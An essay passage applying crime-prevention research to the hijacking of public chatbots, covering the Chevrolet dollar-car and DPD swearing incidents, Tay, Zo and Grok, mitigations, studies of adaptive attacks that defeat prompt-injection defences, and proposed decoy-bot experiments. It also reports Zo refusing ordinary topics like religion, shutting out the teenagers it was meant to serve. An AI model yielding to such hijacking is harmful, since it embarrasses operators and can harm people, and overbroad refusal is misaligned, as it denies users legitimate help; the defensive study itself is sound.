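The only published count of the copycats comes from Fullpath (2023), which reported 3,000 attempts to get the bot to say silly things and said 99% of them failed. The other 1% would be about 30 successes. The company also counted hundreds of attempts to hack the chat, all unsuccessful. Fullpath is the bot's vendor and had a strong interest in favorable figures that week, and it didn't explain what it counted as an attempt. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* includes a statement from Fullpath that it had thwarted all 3,000 attempts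 at hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. That statement may be true if "hacking" means stealing dealership data, which nobody seems to have managed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused and kept returning to the subject of cars.

If the 1% is roughly right, the case shows how screenshots can mislead, because a handful of posts went viral and nobody shared the thousands of refusals. Aharon Horwitz, Fullpath's chief executive, told Business Insider that people "were at it for hours", which suggests they either enjoyed trying or expected to succeed more often than they did.

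It also means that the success rate of hijacking attempts is a poor guide to how much embarrassment to expect. A bot that resists all but 30 of 3,000 attempts sounds robust, but one funny success is enough for the public to remember it as the bot that sold a car for a dollar.

The audience had one benefit, which was alerting Fullpath to the problem. Horwitz received an automatic alert about unusual traffic on Sunday, and an employee found one of the tweets moments later. The team shut the bot down on that dealer's site, then released an update that identifies and bans such users. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian could get nothing interesting out of Fullpath's bots. White's request on Saturday, and any others like it, would probably have gone unnoticed if kept private.

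### The DPD chatbot

A month later, a single customer was enough to hijack a bot. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel through the chat on DPD's British website. The bot could not find the parcel or give him a phone number for someone who could. He began to amuse himself with it, which led to the poem and the swearing mentioned earlier.

Beauchamp posted screenshots on X on 18 January 2024. The BBC reported that one of his posts had 800,000 views within 24 hours. DPD told reporters that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years. It said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately switched off the AI part.

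An update may well explain why the bot was so easy to redirect that week, but not why people cared. Beauchamp had a complaint that many parcel customers share, and he got the company's own bot to repeat it. He was both prankster and critic, and most of the humor came from the company's embarrassment. The incident didn't need copycats to attract attention, and since DPD acted within about a day, few people can have had time to imitate him.

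Neither chat had a live audience, but strangers saw the results of both within hours. Although privacy didn't prevent these scandals, it may have prevented others, because a private prank reaches the public only if the prankster posts it and the post spreads.

A screenshot is also weaker proof than a public reply because anyone can fake one in a few minutes. The Autopian said it couldn't confirm the Chevrolet conversations without seeing such answers itself, although Fullpath later acknowledged the poem, the computer program and the dollar price. The operator of a private bot could use this doubt to deny everything, but that would be unwise if its logs contain the same conversations.

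### Clean trains and permanent trophies

The best-known case of an operator removing the audience is the New York subway. Graffiti writers had covered most of the city's trains by the early 1980s, and many of them wanted to see their names travel across the city. Sloan-Howitt and Kelling (1990), in *Subway Graffiti in New York City*, describe the programme that ended this. From May 1984, once the transit authority had cleaned a car, it would not run that car in service with graffiti on it again. Staff either cleaned off new paint promptly or took the car out of service. The authority added cars to the programme gradually, and in May 1989 it withdrew the last train with graffiti on it.

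Graffiti writers could still paint, but almost nobody saw the result. Criminologists often cite this as proof that denying the reward works where arrests had not. Cleaning was probably important, but it can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the transit authority also guarded the clean trains, made its yards more secure and was buying new cars that were easier to clean. The programme took five years and had no comparison group, and Kelling had worked for the authority as a consultant.

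The larger difficulty is that a bot's operator doesn't control everywhere its output can be seen. A graffiti writer in 1984 could photograph his work on a train before the cleaners reached it, but the photograph would reach only his friends and perhaps a magazine, while a screenshot of a bot can now reach millions. The graffiti writer also needed a large reward to justify spending hours in a dark yard next to an electrified rail, whereas someone who has spent two minutes typing needs very little.

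Website defacement is closer to the problem bot operators face. Owners usually restore a defaced page as soon as they notice the damage, but by then the defacer has often sent a copy to an archive, which keeps it after the page is repaired. Comparitech investigated the defacers' community and found that their main reason for defacing sites was to be noticed. It reports that Zone-H, the archive described earlier, had stored more than 14 million defacements since 2002 and marks the most prestigious with a star.

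Many defacers also use the page itself to find an audience. Balduzzi, Flores and colleagues analysed about 13 million archived defacements by 104,135 attackers, an average of roughly 125 each, in *A Deep Dive into Defacement*. A quarter of the pages displayed an email address and 8% a Twitter contact, although leaving out contact details would have been safer. Like the other Zone-H figures, these exclude attackers who don't publicise their attacks.

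*On the Relevance of Social Media Platforms in Predicting The Volume* (Maimon, Fukuda and colleagues, 2017) tests whether defacers with an audience attack more. The researchers took the 2,824 defacements that 352 hackers reported to Zone-H from May to July 2017, then searched for each hacker's alias on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and for personal websites. About half the hackers had at least one of these, and they averaged 10.25 defacements in the period, against 4.25 for the rest. Analyzed separately, Facebook and Twitter accounts predicted more attacks, while YouTube accounts and personal websites did not.

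They interpreted this as a sign that social media teach and motivate hackers, which would fit two of the three things an audience does. But the causation could easily run the other way. A committed hacker is more likely to open an account for his hacking identity, and an alias that appears in many attacks is easier to find. The researchers checked that the accounts were older than the attacks they counted, but that doesn't rule out this explanation if the hackers had already been active for years. The researchers also didn't read what the hackers posted.

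Maimon and colleagues also found that hackers with a social media account reported 2.42 times as many weekday attacks as those without, and 2.41 times as many weekend attacks. They claimed that social media use went with more attacks only on weekdays, and argued that this was because fewer people are online at weekends to admire or help. But the two differences are practically the same size, and the weekend estimate is less precise only because there were fewer weekend attacks. Their study is therefore consistent with the idea that an audience encourages attacks, but it does not support the more specific claim that attackers time their attacks to suit the audience.

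### Private replies

The most direct way to remove a live audience is to answer in private. A bot on a social network can reply by direct message, perhaps with a fixed public line saying it has done so, so that people who want a public spectacle have to create it themselves.

With a benefit of 1 + 0.5A and a cost of 2, the invented prankster stops only if A falls from 8 to below 2, so private replies would have to remove more than three quarters of the attention he expects. If the bot also adds one unit of tedious effort to his cost, halving the attention is enough. Beauchamp's reward didn't fall, but most people who post a screenshot get only a few likes from friends. A prankster who knows this should expect little attention, though one who has just seen Bakke's post may expect more.

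Customers lose hardly anything when a parcel company answers them privately, since nobody else needs to know where their parcel is. Readers lose more when a bot that corrects false rumours or explains a new tax rule answers privately, because one public answer can serve thousands of them. Privacy also hides mistakes. Anyone could see what Tay was doing, but BuzzFeed News discovered what Zo was saying about the Quran only because a reporter happened to talk to it. An operator that moves its bot into private messages should expect fewer warnings from outsiders, and has to read more of its own logs to compensate.

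In January 2026 xAI restricted what Grok could do in public replies on X because users were misusing its image editing. They had been tagging Grok under photographs of women, and sometimes children, and getting it to redraw them in bikinis or less. This wasn't hijacking, because xAI had offered image editing as a feature. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January xAI began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account on X. Less than a week later X announced that the account would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

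The subscriber limit was a poor test of removing the audience because subscribers could still get such images in public. People who didn't pay could use Grok's separate app, so the limit mostly added a price and made users easier to identify. The ban followed so soon that a fall in the number of images couldn't show the separate effect of either change.

### Reviewed and delayed posting

An operator that needs public replies can have someone review them before they are posted, though this becomes less practical as volume grows. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. At five seconds per tweet, reviewing them would have taken eight or nine people working without a break, and more at busy times. At the same pace, one person could review a day's replies from a small company's bot that posts 200 a day in about 17 minutes.

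A filter can reduce the number of replies people have to review by holding back only the doubtful ones. If it had stopped 5% of Tay's tweets, checking them would have taken one person less than 30 seconds of each minute. The reviewer would still miss any harmful replies the filter let through, and attackers would look for ways to produce them. Reviewers also need to see the message the bot is answering, because "yes, absolutely" can be a dreadful reply to some questions.

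Posting every reply an hour late, even if nobody reviews it, would spoil much of the fun for pranksters. They could no longer adjust their wording every few seconds, and a crowd would have nothing to watch live. The delay would also give the operator an hour to notice 300 strange requests in the queue. But someone who asks a transport company whether his train is running can't wait an hour, so a delay is more suitable for bots that comment or entertain than for bots that answer practical questions. No published trial seems to have measured how delay affects hijackings.

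### Fast deletion

Deletion seems like the nearest equivalent to cleaning the trains. It limits how many people see a reply where it was posted, and it removes both the link that proves the reply is genuine and the thread others could copy from. It also does almost no harm to honest users, as long as the operator deletes only replies that should never have been posted.

Deleting a hijacked bot's posts comes too late to stop users from keeping proof of what they made it say, because a screenshot takes a second or two. Microsoft deleted many of Tay's worst tweets, but Fortune still quoted one of them the next day. Deletion can also attract attention. When users suspected that Microsoft was editing Tay's tweets, some started a campaign under the slogan "Justice for Tay".

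Deleting a bad post works better the sooner it happens, because anyone who has seen the post could have copied it. If a bot's post gets 1,000 views an hour, about 17 people will have seen it after a minute, and many thousands by the next morning. Only software can let an operator delete a post within a minute, and software that recognises a bad reply that quickly could usually have checked it before posting. Deletion therefore works best as a backup for whatever the check missed. The operator should keep its own copy of a deleted post, since it will need to know what the bot said and why.

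### Dull refusals

A funny refusal still entertains the audience. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that when Microsoft's chatbot Zo was asked whether Donald Trump was racist, it replied that such language was "just not a good look" and added an emoji. Several news sites printed replies of this kind. Zo sometimes ended a conversation by saying it was better than the user, which almost invites another attempt.

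Automat, which built customer bots, made software that distinguished customers who were angry for a reason from people who swore at the bot for fun, and answered the second group with an expressionless face. Andy Mauro, the chief executive, told Quartz that this worked really well, but gave no figures. Fullpath's bots seem to have ended up giving similarly dull responses, since The Autopian's tests after the viral weekend produced only refusals to discuss anything but cars. Such refusals give people nothing to post and make trying again tedious.

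Refusals can also affect honest users. Quartz's reporter talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. Zo replied sympathetically when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, but when she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It sounded annoyed when she mentioned a bar mitzvah, but not when she mentioned a plan to meet at church. Microsoft had evidently blocked the subjects that trolls had used against Tay, which also shut out the Jewish and Muslim teenagers whom Zo was supposed to befriend.

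Zo reacted to single words, but a current model can usually tell a bullied teenager from a troll, so an operator can now use dull refusals with much less harm to ordinary users. That harm is smallest for a shop's bot, because customers have little reason to bring up religion, and greatest for a bot that offers company or general conversation. Even that bot can decline one request in a flat sentence and continue the conversation, which Zo often could not do.

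### Not repeating a stranger's words

The best outputs to show off are often sentences the attacker wrote, because a company's official account repeating a stranger's exact words is funnier and more damaging than one saying something odd. Tay had a repeat function that let strangers do this directly. Fullpath described the dollar car incident similarly, as people getting the bot to repeat a price after them.

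Ordinary software can check for this without understanding either text. It could compare each reply with the messages before it and hold back any reply that shares, say, eight consecutive words with something the stranger wrote. The limit would have to be high enough to allow common polite phrases but low enough to catch short slogans. The operator would have to exempt what a bot ought to repeat, such as names, addresses and order numbers, and a bot that translates or proofreads couldn't use the rule at all.

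Most shops and reply bots would lose little from the check, because customers rarely need their own sentences repeated. Attackers could get round it by asking for a paraphrase, or by supplying the words in code as the thief did with Grok. It also wouldn't stop text that the bot composes itself, such as Beauchamp's poem or Tay's remark about the Holocaust. But it would have stopped people from dictating Tay's tweets word for word, without changing who could talk to the bot or read its answers.

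## Whether blocked attacks move elsewhere, and what the cases can prove

A restaurant that stops its assistant from writing computer code may only send the programmers to a hardware shop's assistant. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked offenders move to another target, time, place or method. A measure can also have the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, and reduce crime beyond the targets it covers, for example because offenders don't know where it stops.

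Displacement matters less to an operator than to everyone else. If every programmer moves from the restaurant's bot to the hardware shop's bot, the restaurant still saves money, but the total amount of hijacking stays the same. A platform such as X, or a vendor whose plugin runs on hundreds of sites, has more reason to care about that total.

### How often displacement happens

The best-known figures come from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. Of the more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention they reviewed, 102 had some evidence on whether crime moved elsewhere. Many of these looked for several forms of displacement, for a total of 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

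The table gives the bot equivalent of each form. The counts for the review come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* and add up to 572, two short of the total.

| What changes | Equivalent for a bot | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Attackers move to the same company's bot on another platform | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Target | They move to another company's bot | 80 | 26 | 19 |
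| Method | They reword the message, or plant it on a page the bot will read | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Offence | They change their goal, for example from pranks to free computing | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Time | They wait until the staff have gone home | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| Offender | Another kind of attacker replaces those who gave up | Not listed | – | – |

In the often-cited totals, benefits spread about as often as crime moved, but only because diffusion was common in the checks of nearby places, where streets next to a protected one often became safer too. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Those less encouraging figures are probably the better guide for bots, which have no neighbouring streets.

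Even so, most checks found no displacement of any form. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The counts are rough because, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a looser standard than proof. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move somewhere that keeps no records. A hijacker who moves from a shop's bot to a bot abroad would be very hard to follow.

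### The cost of moving to another bot

A burglar who finds one street well guarded has to travel to another and learn its exits and its neighbours' habits. Displaced crime therefore becomes rarer with distance from the original spot, a pattern the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls "familiarity decay". Someone with a message that redirects one bot, by contrast, can paste it into the next within seconds, and shared plugins and published lists of targets make this easier.

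Whether an attacker moves to another target depends on what he wanted. The Center expects people who offend for money to look for other targets with a similar payoff, and expects casual or expressive offenders to be more likely to stop. It gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security.

Under the attacker's rule, some pranksters whose bot is blocked will move to another, and others will stop. Suppose the invented prankster, with F = 1, p = 0.5 and A = 8, finds his usual bot blocked, and the effort of finding and attacking another is 2.5. If the new bot is just as funny, his expected benefit is still 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, so he moves. But a joke often depends on its target, as Ashley Beauchamp's poem about DPD did. If the same trick on an unknown florist's bot is worth only 1 in attention, the benefit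 falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and he stops. Repetition also lowers the benefit, because the tenth bot to insult its owner gets fewer reposts than the first.

Someone who wants free computing can use one shop's bot as well as another's. Thieves have fewer alternatives because few bots control money or accounts, but they have good reason to search for the ones that do.

### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

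The closest online evidence concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Customers need almost no skill, and police believe most of them are minors. Switching to another booter takes little more than a search and a new account, so booters are a better comparison for public bots than burglary is.

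*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police action against booters with weekly counts of attacks recorded by decoy servers. In October 2016, a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks were about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses and took seven booters offline, and attacks were about 32% lower for ten weeks afterward.

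Some customers did move to surviving booters. One ended up with about 60% of the market, and smaller ones sometimes broke down under the extra demand. The closure of another large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018 reduced attacks worldwide by about a fifth for three weeks, but attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled. Collier and colleagues attribute that rise to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

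A larger operation had less lasting results. In December 2022 police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of them returned under new addresses, typically within a day. These sites had 80–90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks, partly because new booters opened. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned and the number of attacks hardly changed.

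The researchers also logged attempts to visit the seized sites. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses they recorded were used to try more than one site, so many customers already knew of an alternative. The operation may also have deterred people from using booters that weren't seized, an effect called diffusion of benefits. British police had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and a member of a hacking forum advised others to avoid booters altogether.

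Displacement online can therefore be almost complete and still take weeks. It would probably be faster for public bots, because they are free, easy to find and usually legal to talk to. But booter customers want a particular result, such as knocking an opponent out of a game, and still want it after a seizure, whereas someone who wanted to make a recruitment bot meow may lose interest before finding another bot.

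### Skilled attackers change their method

Attackers can also stay with the same bot and change what they write. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study Willison summarised, measured how much difference this makes. It tested 12 published defences of four kinds: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

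Two defences based on extra instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% once the attacks were adapted to them. For one of the trained models, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One of the hidden checks failed against 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of it, and against 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

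The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't predict how often a casual user will hijack a shop's bot. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could hold at all, not how much work it took to break. When attacking the filters, their software had access to the filter's suspicion score for each attempt, which a public bot would not normally reveal. They accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though stacking several did not stop a determined attacker.

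Once skilled attackers share their methods, casual attackers can use them too. A filter may therefore protect a bot from casual attackers for months and then fail against all of them in an afternoon. Its protection over a year depends on how often someone publishes a way past it and how quickly the operator responds.

### Which hijackings become known

Most of the evidence about public bots comes from incidents, which usually become known because the attack succeeded and was funny or costly. Nobody keeps a general count of the attempts that failed or of the bots that strangers left alone. Fullpath's figure of 3,000 attempts is a rare exception, but it covers only one unusual weekend.

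This makes it risky to compare famous cases with each other. Suppose that 18 of 20 well-known hijackings involved bots that didn't require visitors to sign in, and that 90% of all public bots don't require it either. Then 18 of 20 is what one would expect if signing in made no difference, so the cases wouldn't be evidence for requiring it. An operator can't tell whether a feature protects bots without knowing how common it is among bots that nobody hijacked.

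Some kinds of attack are also more likely to become public. Pranksters advertise their successes, but thieves have good reason to keep a useful method secret, and people who use a shop's bot for homework leave nothing for a journalist to find. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate the share of pranks. They may also exaggerate the size of thefts, because small thefts of $50 or so don't make the news.

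Single cases can still settle some points. One failure disproves a claim that a defence always works. A detailed record can also show, without a comparison group, which step an attack depended on. In Meta's case, it was the missing email check. But such a record can't show how many attackers a change would discourage or what they would do next, because both depend on people's decisions.

### Fading novelty

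Operators tend to change a bot just after an attack has gone viral, when the number of attempts is at its highest and likely to fall anyway. Suppose two similar shops' bots each receive 1,000 attempts in the week after a popular post. One shop adds a limit on messages and the other does nothing. A month later, the counts are:

| Bot | Attempts in the first week | Attempts a month later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
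| With the new limit | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Without it | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |

Attempts on the first shop's bot fell by 80% after the shop added the limit, but attempts on the other bot fell by the same percentage without one. The best estimate of the limit's effect on attempts is therefore zero. If attempts on the first bot had instead fallen to 100, the estimated effect would be a halving of the expected 200, not the whole 90% fall. The limit might also have made the remaining attempts less successful, so an evaluation has to count attempts and successes separately.

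Something like this happened with booters. Vu and colleagues compared the period after the December 2022 seizures with the same season a year earlier, when there had been no comparable operation. By their estimates, converted here to percentages, one set of decoy servers recorded 37% fewer attacks than expected around Christmas 2021 and 39% fewer after the seizures. In a network security company's figures, the type of attack that booters mostly sell fell by about 18% in the first period and 16% in the second. Vu and colleagues still think the police had some effect, because two other datasets had a clear drop only after the seizures, but they warn that the holidays may explain part of it.

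The bot cases have similar confounders. Within a few days of the Chevrolet weekend, Fullpath's update blocked some users, the joke got old, and reporters moved on to other subjects. The update may have worked well, but the timing alone can't show that.

### What counts as a good test

The NSCR review required a score of at least three on the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, a standard ranking of research designs. To score three, researchers must measure crime before and after a change, both where the change was made and in a comparable group without it. Only the warning-banner experiments qualified for the review, and none of the bot cases from 2016 to 2026 would.

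The adverts mentioned earlier, which seemed to steer young people away from denial-of-service attacks, show why the comparison group matters. Britain's National Crime Agency paid for them from December 2017 to June 2018, to tell people searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped rising while attacks on American ones kept rising, and Collier and colleagues believed the adverts had caused a clear and lasting reduction. European police forces then adopted the idea.

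Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested such campaigns in more countries. Using records of about two million attacks, they compared six countries that ran campaigns in 2021 and 2022 with six similar countries that did not. The effects were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The British campaign used different adverts at a different time, so it may still have worked, but the earlier comparison of two countries was weak support for a policy that spread across a continent.

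Collier and colleagues' results on police action have a related weakness. They looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and matched them to known events. With about a dozen publicised events in under three years, a chance dip could easily fall near one of them. They acknowledged that unknown factors might explain the drops.

At least one newer experiment tested more than banners. Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum (2022), in *Examining the Crime Prevention Claims of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design*, randomly varied the design of computers that hackers had broken into. Some of the changes reduced the number of commands hackers typed and made them less likely to return. This gives some support to the idea that a setting can discourage intruders without threatening them, but a hacker who doesn't return may have gone to someone else's computer. The experiment also doesn't show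 how people behave when the target replies to them.

### Predictions that could fail

Routine activity theory can describe almost any hijacking after the event, and Yar's point about distance online makes this even easier. This is a fair objection to using the theory only to retell a case. The objection is less persuasive if the theory, together with the assumptions about motive in the attacker's rule, excludes some results in advance. The table lists four predictions and what would count against each.

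| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A bot that replies in public attracts more pranks than an otherwise identical bot that replies in private | Both attract about as many |
| A small, tedious obstacle puts off a larger share of pranksters than of thieves | Thieves give up at least as often |
| A lower limit on payments reduces attempted thefts but not pranks, once attackers know about it | Thefts continue as before, or pranks fall just as much |
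| Blocked pranksters mostly stop, while people who want money or free computing try similar bots | Pranksters turn up at other bots just as often |

These are real tests only if researchers decide how to measure value, visibility and guardianship before they see who was attacked. Otherwise, supporters can rescue any failed prediction by redefining a term. Some predictions have already failed online. In one study, countries with emergency response teams did not have fewer defaced websites, and in another, a person's wealth hardly affected their chance of becoming a victim of online crime. Supporters can reply, probably correctly, that both studies measured the theory's concepts badly, but the reply would be stronger if they had named a better measure beforehand.

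### An experiment with decoy bots

Researchers could test the prediction about public replies by setting up bots for invented small companies, all with the same model, instructions and amount of advertising. They would randomly assign each bot to reply in public or in private, and to require visitors to sign in or not. They would then count the people who tried to hijack each bot, their attempts and their successes. Reviewers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would sort the attempts by apparent motive.

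The number of bots needed depends on how unevenly attackers are spread. Suppose an ordinary decoy attracts an average of 20 attackers in 12 weeks, with a standard deviation of 20, and private replies halve both figures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each side needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (20² + 10²) / (20 − 10)² ≈ 39 bots.

Eighty bots would therefore be enough, with 20 in each of the four combinations, and the same 80 could test the sign-in requirement. If a few bots went viral and doubled both standard deviations, each side would need about 157 bots.

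Counting attempts is feasible. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated exposed language model servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated scans, but some were attempts at prompt injection, information theft or abuse of computing power. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, so an experiment that counted messages instead of attackers could be very misleading.

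Those decoys had no model behind them. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) defends the same choice for its own decoys, which answer from prewritten text, never carry out a request and can't connect to other systems. Such decoys are safe and cheap, and they give attackers no model to manipulate, but they wouldn't work for this experiment because a prankster who gets only stock answers has nothing to post. The experiment would need a real model with no access to money, private data or tools, plus a filter to keep the worst replies from appearing in public.

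Displacement could also distort the results. Suppose each decoy would attract 20 attackers if none required sign-in. Requiring it on half of the decoys puts off ten attackers at each, and five of those ten move to an open decoy. The open decoys then average 25 attackers and the others ten. The requirement appears to cut attacks by 60%, although it put off half of the attackers and reduced the total for each pair of decoys only from 40 to 35. Researchers could avoid this by creating separate groups of decoys, perhaps in different languages, and requiring sign-in for every decoy in some groups and none in others. If the decoys shared one sign-in system, researchers could also see which attackers moved between them. Internet addresses are a poorer guide, because one person can use several. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, but some of the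 people using them may have reached the other decoys from different addresses.

Some attackers would recognize a decoy and stay away. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an automated attacker that identified 97% of a set of decoys when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% when they did not. Critics of the banner experiments have also complained that researchers could not tell human intruders from automated ones. A decoy is therefore better suited to studying careless human pranksters than professional thieves, provided researchers can separate people from software.

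A company that supplies bots to hundreds of real businesses could run a better version of this experiment by introducing a change on a random half of its customers' sites and comparing them with the rest for a few months. Because these sites have real visitors, the company could also measure how many honest customers the change drives away, which isn't possible with decoys.
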